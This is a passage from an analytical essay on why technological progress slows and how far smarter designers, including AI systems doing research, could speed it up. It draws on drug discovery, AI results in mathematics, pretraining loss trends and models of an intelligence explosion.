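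Separating fishing-out from demand is much harder. Suppose a billion dollars buys ten new drugs for infections or half a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and these rates never change. An industry that spends 90% of its money on infections and the rest on Alzheimer's gets about nine drugs per billion dollars. If cheap generic antibiotics then lead it to reverse those shares, it gets about one and a half. Measured productivity has fallen sixfold, although nobody has become worse at finding either kind of drug. Demand caused the shift, but the fall looks exactly like fishing-out. In one sense it is fishing-out, because the industry has finished with the diseases that were easier to treat.

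Figures for single diseases would help separate the two. If the cost of a new drug stayed level within each disease, the shift towards harder diseases would explain the national decline. If it rose within each disease, researchers would have to consider tighter regulation, larger trials, wasteful spending or a real shortage of good candidates. Even then, they would need to know how each failed drug had scored in its early tests, and companies have little reason to publish those results.

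## Which causes a smarter designer could overcome

Drug companies gained little from making and screening far more molecules, because their tests were poor at picking out the ones that would work. Trying more things is only one of four ways a designer could be smarter, and each helps against different causes of slowing progress.

### Four ways to be smarter

*More trials* means testing more candidate designs in the same time.

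*Wider knowledge* means knowing more fields, which lets a designer combine ideas that specialists never see together. If ten specialists know 100 ideas each, each can try 4,950 pairs, for a total of 49,500. One designer who knows all ten fields can try 499,500 pairs.

*Better judgement* means picking out the good candidates before testing them.

*Better choice of problem* means working where there is most to gain. Closing half the gap between a machine and its limit would get about 0.4% more work out of the record motor, but about 13% more electricity out of the record tandem solar cell.

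| | Physical bound | Fishing-out | Complexity cost | Shrinking demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More trials | No help | Helps a little or a lot, depending on how rare good designs are | Helps if tests are quick | Little help |
| Wider knowledge | May reveal that the limit is design-specific | Opens new pools of ideas | Removes much of the study | May suggest a new use |
| Better judgement | No help | Wastes fewer tests on bad ideas | Needs fewer slow tests | Avoids products nobody wants |
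| Better choice of problem | Finds a technology with more headroom | Finds a fresher pool | Finds parts that engineers can improve separately | Finds what buyers will pay for |

### A thousand times as many trials

We can estimate the size of the first of these abilities by modeling research as random draws. Suppose a field has tested 1,000 designs and a new designer tests a million.

| | Uniform (has a ceiling) | Exponential tail | Power-law tail, exponent 2 |
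|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 trials | 0.999 | 7.5 | 56 |
| Best of 1,000,000 trials | 0.999999 | 14.4 | about 1,770 |
| Gain | Almost nil | About 7 units | About 32-fold |

Under the power law, a thousandfold increase in trials multiplies performance by about 32 wherever the field starts, because performance grows with the square root of the number of trials. Under the exponential tail, the same increase always adds about 7 units, which matters less in a mature field. Going from a thousand trials to a million nearly doubles performance, from 7.5 units to 14.4, but going from a million to a billion raises it by only about half.

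These gains come only once. If a field's total number of trials doubles every ten years, it would reach a thousandfold increase on its own in about a century. The designer makes that century of progress sooner, but then faces the same odds on each new trial that the field would have faced a hundred years later.

Better judgement about which ideas to test can produce the same gain with far fewer tests. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas on paper but can test only ten, and the distribution of the ideas' values has an exponential tail.

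| Ideas the laboratory tests | Expected best | Random tests needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Any ten | 2.9 | 10 |
| Ten from the best 100 | 5.2 | 100 |
| The best ten | 7.5 | 1,000 |

A laboratory that runs one ten-day test at a time needs 27 years for 1,000 tests and 100 days for ten. A designer who thinks a thousand times faster cannot shorten the tests, but one with perfect judgement can skip 990 of them. Once the laboratory can pick the best idea on its list, better judgement no longer helps, and only a longer or better list would.

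### Whether fishing-out depends on who is fishing

Thorstad argues that recruiting artificial researchers cannot eliminate fishing-out because it is "a feature of problems, not agents". He accepts that AI handles large amounts of knowledge well, which would relieve the burden of knowledge. He also allows that artificial researchers might be more intelligent, learn faster and specialise less.

Thorstad's argument mixes two ideas: that every searcher's results decline as they work through a pool, and that the same problems are hard for everyone. The first is very hard to dispute if the pool is fixed. In his fishing analogy, the remaining fish live deeper, but whether someone can reach them also depends on the length of their line. If people and AI found the same problems hard, an AI about as able as a good mathematician would solve almost none of the problems that mathematicians had left unsolved.

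In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, all by an internal AI model, covering 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

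That is a lot, given that mathematicians had already looked for problems they could solve in this set. But some problems stay open because few people have tried them, and these may be easy. Nine per cent therefore overstates how much the model's abilities differ from mathematicians'. Problems that many experts have worked on for a long time are a better test.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the most famous of these. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. According to the hypothesis, all the points that matter for this lie on a single line.

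In August 2026 Anthropic described how an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, who had used Claude to rewrite Bun and is not a mathematician, asked it to try. Claude generated and tested 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and about 60 copies spent a day and a half on the problem. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they found that a series of recent papers could be combined with one that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. This raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

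The first attempt relied on many ideas, and the second made better use of existing knowledge. The second also went much deeper and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, so the two are not cleanly comparable. Still, the papers Claude combined were all available to mathematicians, and anyone who thought to combine them could have found the new bound.

Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. Three months later, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. He announced the result on 20 November in a four-page note and released the proof as code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The next day the Lean community announced its "full confidence" that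 the proof was correct (Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026).

Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for over 160 years without solving it, so neglect cannot explain why it was still open. The mathematician Alpöge and the AI model Claude solved it together. By Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge chose the problem and judged which direction was promising, while Claude contributed to the search itself.

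Cryptography offers a smaller example. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, working with one researcher, had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. Experts had already been examining HAWK for two years.

Other results support Thorstad. More than 3,600 of OpenAI's problems remained entirely unsolved. In 2025 a team of mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that generates and improves candidate solutions, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. We would expect so many ties if many of the records were already close to the best possible, or if AI and people had got stuck in the same places.

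The failures are hard to interpret without knowing what a second attempt would produce. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's model had received most of its problems in a single prompt. If every problem had the same 9.3% chance of being solved on each attempt, a second round would produce another 337 results, and ten rounds would solve about 62% of the list. If the model had already solved every problem it could, a second round would produce nothing. Most likely, the outcome would be between these two, with each round producing less than the last, as Thorstad predicts for any searcher.

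Thorstad is right that replacing people with AI does not end fishing-out. But that is no reason to expect a new kind of researcher to start where human researchers slowed down. Researchers with different abilities find different problems easy, so AI may still find easy problems where people seem to have run out of them.

### Why laboratories gain less than mathematicians

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it needs no laboratory. A computer can often check a proof far faster than a person, so a faster thinker can also test more ideas. A biologist who predicts what a protein does still has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

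Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech that combined a survey of 637 scientists with an analysis of 15 million conversations with Google's AI model Gemini. About 44% of the scientists said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

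A growing backlog of ideas need not bring many more discoveries. Suppose a laboratory has 20 ideas a year and tests them all, and one in ten works, giving two discoveries. AI then triples the number of ideas to 60 a year and saves enough time for the laboratory to test 22. If the laboratory chooses which to test at random, it makes 2.2 discoveries a year, and its backlog grows by 38 ideas a year. If AI could also rank the ideas well enough that one in five of those tested worked, the laboratory would make 4.4.

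That depends on whether the ideas in the backlog are worth testing. Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that it had not measured the ideas' quality, though he suspects that many are plausible. He expects AI to help scientists choose between them. Deciding what to aim for is the hard part, since an easy experiment may teach little and a valuable one may be expensive and likely to fail.

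AI's output also needs checking. The scientists reported saving about seven hours a week on average, but 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it making sure that AI's answers were right. Codreanu points out that checking in mathematics or computer science means reviewing a proof or some code, but in experimental fields it can mean doing the experiment.

The survey also gives some reason to doubt that AI will help scientists choose better problems. Most of the scientists said AI gave them more access to ideas from other fields and made research more ambitious, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. If AI makes familiar work quicker, a scientist may do more of it, even when a harder question would be worth more.

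These answers are opinions about bottlenecks, not measurements of discoveries. Hall also notes that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A larger backlog among heavy users does not show that science as a whole has one. Still, Amdahl's law predicts this pattern when AI speeds up thinking more than experiments.

Robots could in principle run the extra tests. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories, told Hall that today's systems can automate some experiments, mostly in chemistry, that animal work is much harder to automate, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. More automation would therefore help chemists sooner than it would help researchers who study disease in whole animals.

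### Training AI

AI developers can try out ideas on a computer, as mathematicians can, but a full-scale trial may occupy a data centre for months. Their field is also a useful test of forecasts, because progress on one important measure slowed for about three years and then sped up.

A language model such as GPT-4 is first trained to predict the next piece of text, called a token, in an enormous collection of writing. Developers measure this stage, called pretraining, by the *loss*. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how the loss is calculated, using the sentence "I really like chocolate." The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. Developers record the probability it gives to each correct token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A model that always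 gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of zero.

Zero is out of reach on ordinary text. A programmer may name a variable "count" or "total", for example, and nothing earlier in the file settles which. The standard formula therefore has a floor:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*E* is the irreducible floor, *N* is the size of the model and *D* is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants that developers estimate from experiments. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of data increases. The floor resembles a physical bound, but it comes from the unpredictability of the text, and developers have to estimate it by fitting a curve.

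Suppose the floor is 0.50, the other terms each start at 0.20, and *a* and *b* are both 0.3. A tenfold increase in size or data then halves the matching term.

| Model size and data, compared with the start | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 10 times | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 100 times | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 times | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.55 |

Training computation is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data, so each row takes about 100 times as much as the row above and achieves half the improvement. In this example, a developer who enlarged the model without more data could never get below 0.70. Thorstad adds in a footnote that, under the leading formulas, a shortage of one input can hold back the rest.

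Developers can also improve the method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* explains that better algorithms use computation and data more efficiently, so a developer moves down the table as if the model or the data had grown. To find out which improvements had mattered most, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of each year's best public data and best public model design from 2019 to 2025. They then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. The better data had the same effect as 12 times as much computation, and the better designs had the same effect as 3.7 times as much.

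A smarter designer could clearly help here, because one can test different selections of data by training models on them. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do much of this work. But fishing-out may also occur, since the internet contains a limited amount of text and people can filter it only so well. Patel and Han did not test whether artificial text can replace text from the internet. They also warn that large models may gain less from careful filtering than small ones, and that the main benefit of better designs may have been to make very large training runs possible.

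### A slowdown that looked like a wall

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that this measure is the key to understanding how AI advances. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to giving the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

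*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a paper for METR, which measures what AI can do, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The models were tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of their training. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about seven years at the first rate and about one at the second.

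A model's loss can level off for years and then fall again. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Before 2026 this looked much like the end of an S-curve, and a forecaster with only those figures could reasonably have suspected a floor just below 0.9. A later model reached 0.76, which rules out a floor there, whatever made the improvement possible.

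It is unclear whether the faster fall will continue. A post in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes it to OpenAI solving a problem that had kept it from enlarging its pretraining for two years. OpenAI could then apply two years of ordinary human research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described one of the new models in similar terms. If so, the slow years and the fast one should be averaged together. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the autumn of 2026, the loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year, about twice the slow rate and a quarter of the fast one.

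If that account is right, the earlier slowdown had more to do with complexity than with exhausted ideas, because OpenAI had ideas it could not yet make work together in a large training run. It would also mean that people rather than AI systems did most of the work behind the recovery. Pachocki expects AI's contribution to grow, and thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

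The record doesn't include how much OpenAI spent. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis. This matters because, under the growth identity, the loss could have fallen faster through more productive research or through the use of much more computing power. Only more productive research would show that the developers had overcome fishing-out.

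Some of the flat stretch may also come from how OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company changed how it divides text into tokens, and the blog warns that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a passage is 250 tokens long under the old system and 230 under the new one. A model with a loss of 0.90 per token under the old system and one with a loss of 0.98 under the new system have predicted the passage about equally well, although the second looks worse. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement, but the blog doubts this. Anthropic's own curve, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also falls over time.

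Even a real limit to pretraining would not have stopped progress in AI. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for good results such as correct solutions to problems. Kaplan points out that the pretraining loss does not reflect this stage. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. OpenAI had moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, much as Boeing turned from speed to fuel efficiency.

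How much of AI's progress happens outside pretraining is uncertain. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among models anyone can download, capability at a given loss rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier. The plausible range is 35% to 75%, and the figure may not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. The faster fall in loss has not yet produced a matching jump in broad measures of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers suggest models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could hide the change.

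### A verdict for each cause

No designer can overcome a physical bound. Near an apparent bound, a smarter designer can help most by checking whether it is real. Wide knowledge helps most here. The lithography experts of 1977 relied on beliefs about lenses, focus and light-sensitive chemicals, and few people knew all three subjects well enough to question those beliefs. The slow years in pretraining, a much younger field, show that three years of very slow progress need not mean that a limit is near.

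If progress slows because the easiest ideas have already been found (fishing-out), a smarter designer could make large gains, especially where tests are quick and cheap. Progress would leap and then slow again unless the designer kept finding new sources of ideas. The size of the leap depends mainly on how rare very good designs are, which nobody has measured for technology in general. Mathematics shows that AI can still find a great deal in a field that looks nearly exhausted to people, but it is probably the most favourable case.

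Complexity slows progress by requiring more study and calculation and more waiting for physical tests. A smarter designer could take over most of the study and calculation, as Claude did for Bun. The waiting is harder to avoid, and the best remedy is to need fewer tests. About 6% of drugs get through human trials, so companies start about 17 for each success. If better judgement doubled that rate, they would need about eight fewer attempts per success, but the trial of the successful drug would take as long as before.

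A smarter designer can do least about shrinking demand when people already have what they want, as with 8K televisions. Good design can help when the obstacle is price or a nuisance, as it may with supersonic flight. Customers and regulators still decide whether to accept the result.

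## From slowing progress to claims about superhuman AI

One argument against the possibility of very powerful AI starts from slowing progress. It has three premises:

1. Many technologies are improving more slowly than they used to.
2. This shows that they have little headroom.
3. No designer can exceed the headroom.

The conclusion is that a superhuman designer could add little to what people can already do, and would therefore gain little power.

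Many technologies are slowing, but they may still have plenty of room to improve. Progress can slow far from any physical limit as the easy ideas run out, complexity grows or demand shrinks. For example, other airliners stopped getting faster at less than half the speed of Concorde.

The argument also uses "headroom" to mean both the distance to a physical limit, which no designer can exceed, and the room for improvement left in a particular design. A flat chart is at best evidence of a limit on one design. Solid glass fibre, for example, has a minimum signal loss, but a hollow fibre has gone below it.

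### Vinding's argument and the replies

The writer Magnus Vinding makes a similar but weaker claim in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021). He doubts that economic growth rates will rise by orders of magnitude. He writes that most economists expect growth to slow, and that innovation has already slowed. By 2021, the combined speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers was lower than the earlier trend had predicted for the single fastest one. Many machines are also close to hard physical limits. Vinding's examples are electric motors and pumps, which are about 90% efficient, and the best solar panels, which are over 40% efficient.

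One of Vinding's supporting points has not held up. The computation used to train the largest AI systems grew very quickly from 2012 to 2018, but he argued that this growth did not appear to have continued. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training computation grew about 4.5-fold a year on average from 2010 into the 2020s.

In 2022 Vinding argued more generally that AI smarter than people would remove only one of many bottlenecks. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon, for example, takes mines, factories, power stations and instruments as well as clever people. He pointed out that computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950, yet growth in the world economy fell from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s.

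That comparison is weak evidence about AI that can do research. Arithmetic is a small part of most research, so speeding it up enormously still leaves people to do nearly all the rest. Automating most of the rest could have a much larger effect, although the physical bottlenecks would remain.

Readers of the 2022 post disagreed about whether machines near their limits are typical. One called the examples cherry-picked and listed others with plenty of room to improve. This reader said that heat pumps were far below their limit, a typical field turned only about 0.1% of its sunlight into food, and rock-crushing machines were about 1% efficient. Vinding replied that he had meant to show that some important technologies are near their limits, not that most are.

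Another reader objected that a list of nearly perfect machines cannot show that few technologies have room to grow, especially since progress often comes from inventing new ones. Vinding agreed that many fields are far from their limits, but claimed that some of the largest past gains cannot happen again. For example, the time to send a message from London to New York fell from about ten days by steamship to minutes by telegraph in the 1860s, and today it could fall by at most a few thousandths of a second.

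The reader replied that people could have said the same two thousand years ago, when farming, cities and trade had already brought their one-off gains. In this view, progress always uses up the easy ideas, but growth has sped up anyway because more people looked for new ones. Vinding answered that adding people no longer speeds up growth. The world economy has doubled about three times since 1960, and growth has slowed even though the number of researchers has risen steeply. The reader accepted that falling growth rates count against an explosion.

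Vinding's limited claim survives these objections, but we can infer little from it about what AI could design. Showing that most technologies are nearly finished would require a systematic survey, which neither side did. A system can also improve even if one of its parts is nearly perfect. A pumping station with a flawless motor can still save energy by using wider pipes, since doubling a pipe's diameter cuts friction losses by a factor of about 30 at the same flow.

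### Thorstad's case

Thorstad argues against the "singularity hypothesis", which holds that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He is willing to assume that AI may approach human intelligence, and doubts only that it would then improve so fast for so long. If intelligence grew 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the same increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months.

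He gives five reasons for doubt:

- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process.
- Resources and the laws of physics constrain growth.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

None of these depends on the premise that slowing technologies have little room left to improve. Thorstad treats scarce ideas, bottlenecks and physical constraints as separate problems, any of which could slow AI. Some of his physical constraints are not fixed limits. For example, the constraint from the rising cost of chip factories could ease if buyers paid more.

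Thorstad is convincing when he criticises the evidence for sustained growth. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to invent the computer while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of a field, when easy ideas were plentiful, cannot show that large returns will continue.

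His argument about computing power is less secure, because it depends on how ability is measured. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings and several other tasks. But the Elo scale used for chess is logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. If each doubling of computing power adds 100 points, the program's rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating its original version grow exponentially, reaching about 316 to one after ten doublings.

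### How far away the limits are

Distant limits don't necessarily mean fast progress either. The most detailed estimates of how much further AI could improve are in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, which describes it as a rough research note. It measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as extra computing power. If a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the computation, effective compute has risen tenfold.

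| Source of improvement | Headroom, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 12 |
| Chip technology | about 6 |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | about 14 |

For software, Forethought starts from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. It assumed that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹ operations. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently, so software's efficiency could improve by five orders of magnitude before it matches the brain's. Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude for improving on the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution found the brain's design by blind search. The total is nine to 15 orders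 of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

Of the 12 orders of magnitude, the first five are better supported, because brains show that such efficient learning is possible. That doesn't mean it is easy to discover, since evolution spent hundreds of millions of years shaping the brain a baby starts with. The other seven are largely a matter of judgement.

The chip estimate comes from Landauer's bound, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule at room temperature. Forethought assumes that one arithmetic operation erases about ten bits. Turning two 8-bit numbers into one erases eight bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. A chip at the bound could therefore do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ in 2025. The gap is 6.5 orders of magnitude, but only about two of those are achievable without a new kind of chip.

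Ten erasures per operation is optimistic. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains a few hundred logic gates, and most of them discard information. If each operation erased 300 bits, the headroom would be five orders of magnitude. But reversible computing could go beyond the bound.

Forethought uses available energy to estimate how far chip production could grow. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could perhaps grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow roughly 300,000 times as much energy for AI. Capturing all the Sun's output would add another nine orders of magnitude.

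The estimates add up to 23 orders of magnitude with energy from Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy. These are ceilings, and Forethought warns that progress could slow long before reaching them because of diminishing returns, regulation or other factors. Software that became ten times as efficient every year would improve by 12 orders of magnitude in 12 years, while software that became 1% more efficient every year would take almost 2,800 years.

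*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests one way to forecast progress from a ceiling on it. Twelve orders of magnitude is about 40 doublings. If progress is equally likely to stop after any number of them, we should expect about 20. This assumption reflects ignorance about when progress will stop, and evidence of fishing-out or a bottleneck would be a reason to expect fewer doublings.

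Headroom can also be large on one measure and small on another. In the earlier pretraining example, 12 orders of magnitude more computation would lower the loss only from 0.90 to about 0.51, just above its floor of 0.50. Even that drop could matter a great deal, since a smaller one took OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to groundbreaking mathematics.

### When fishing-out fails to slow self-improving AI

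If AI does the research, easy ideas can run out while progress speeds up. In Jones's equation, the growth rate is research effort multiplied by δ/*A*^β. Let *A* now stand for the quality of AI software. Better software also increases research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones. Suppose effort grows as *A*^λ. Then

growth rate = δ × *A*^λ / *A*^β = δ × *A*^(λ−β)

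Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal and slows if λ is smaller. If doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers and none of their work overlaps, λ is 1. Duplicated work lowers λ, as it does for people, while smarter researchers raise it.

The table shows how long each doubling takes if λ is 1 and the first takes a year.

| β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
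|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 12 months | 14 months | 17 months | 20 months | 25 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 1,023 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, because each doubling takes more research than the one before. In the top row, each doubling takes 41% more research, but there are twice as many researchers to do it.

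Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Its efficiency doubles after two papers, which take two months, and the same chips can then run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months, and progress is slowing. If it takes only three, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up.

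Most inventions that help researchers have a λ close to zero. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which saved time for researchers everywhere, including those at Xerox designing better photocopiers. But photocopying was such a small part of their work that the feedback died out almost immediately.

To estimate the strength of the feedback in AI, Eth and Davidson use a quantity called *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. In the notation above, *r* is λ/β, so progress accelerates when *r* is greater than 1. They cite these central estimates from the research group Epoch AI:

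| Type of software | *r* |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimising under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Most estimates of *r* are above 1, but the range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, so progress there could either speed up or slow down. Eth and Davidson raise their overall guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures miss some kinds of improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even. Using Bloom's figures with a λ of 1, *r* would be about 0.3 for the whole economy and 5 for computer chips, so the forecast can depend on which one is used for comparison.

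Progress can be fast even when *r* is below 1. If *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, Eth and Davidson calculate that AI software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year. After that, progress would slow considerably.

### Experiments, equipment and bounds

The equation treats research as thinking, but AI developers also have to run experiments. In the extreme case, progress depends only on the number of experiments, and a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number. Extra AI researchers then add nothing, so λ is zero and any β above zero makes growth slow down. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If that continued, λ would stay above zero.

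Training a new model can also take months, so software cannot double every five days if each doubling requires a full training run. Developers could train smaller models or improve existing ones, and more efficient methods shorten training. But they might use those savings to train larger models, which would take as long as before.

Laboratories and factories matter more outside software. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows how much depends on whether researchers can work in parallel if research effort grows ten-million-fold. If useful effort rises as the 0.75 power of total effort, a value that Bloom and colleagues also use, research initially goes about 178,000 times as fast. If useful effort rises only with the logarithm, because most of the remaining work is waiting for one experiment before starting the next, it goes about 13 times as fast. Both formulas can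 give the same effect for a small increase in researchers today, so present data may not distinguish them.

The equation has no upper limit either. When λ is greater than β, it predicts infinite performance in finite time, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson point out that signals take time to cross a chip, and that a fixed amount of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs. They expect *r* to fall as AI nears such limits, and accept that it might fall much earlier for other reasons.

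### Recalcitrance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combines all these obstacles into one number, "recalcitrance", which is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In his model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals "optimization power" (design effort weighted by its quality) divided by recalcitrance. This is the growth identity in another form, with recalcitrance as the inverse of research productivity.

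Physical limits, exhausted ideas and complexity can all raise recalcitrance, so we can't identify the cause just from knowing that recalcitrance has doubled. If the cause is a slow test, a faster one could lower recalcitrance within months, but near a physical limit it keeps rising whatever anyone does.

Bostrom derives explosive growth by assuming that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, falls as the system's intelligence rises. His example is a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months with constant effort, which he says roughly matches the history of chips and software. Thorstad objects that effort on chips rose 18-fold.

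That correction is right but matters less than it seems to, because the effort needed to add each transistor still fell enormously. With chips' β of 0.2 and a λ of 1, growth would still accelerate. Thorstad has a stronger objection, that a computer with a million times as many transistors is not a million times as intelligent. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can answer that extra transistors can run more AI researchers, even if they are no smarter. The argument then depends on λ, which measures how much those extra researchers contribute.

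### The disagreement in late 2026

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He was struck by how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics, where it combined persistence with knowledge of many neighbouring fields. He expected the same method to work even better in AI research, because developers mainly want to know whether a new technique improves a model and often don't need a theory of why.

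Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years before it was published in 2017. If so, the ideas needed for an invention can exist for some time before anyone combines them, though one case doesn't show how many such inventions remain.

He also reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic, found the company progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and attributed most of the speed-up to the company's use of AI. This is good evidence that AI now helps with AI research, so λ is above zero. It doesn't show that λ is greater than β, because a useful tool can double the speed of research once without causing further doublings.

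Cindy Wu objected in a response to the essay that the hard part of AI research is defining a good measure of progress. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that developers already have several, such as the loss on unseen text or the time an AI takes to master an unfamiliar video game. These measures are useful but don't cover everything people want from AI. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't replace his video editor.

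Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced that AI can speed up its own development so much. He co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, the source of the *r* estimates that Eth and Davidson use. In the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says the main dispute is about a feedback loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. He doubts there is enough evidence to expect the loop to continue for many orders of magnitude. He puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%.

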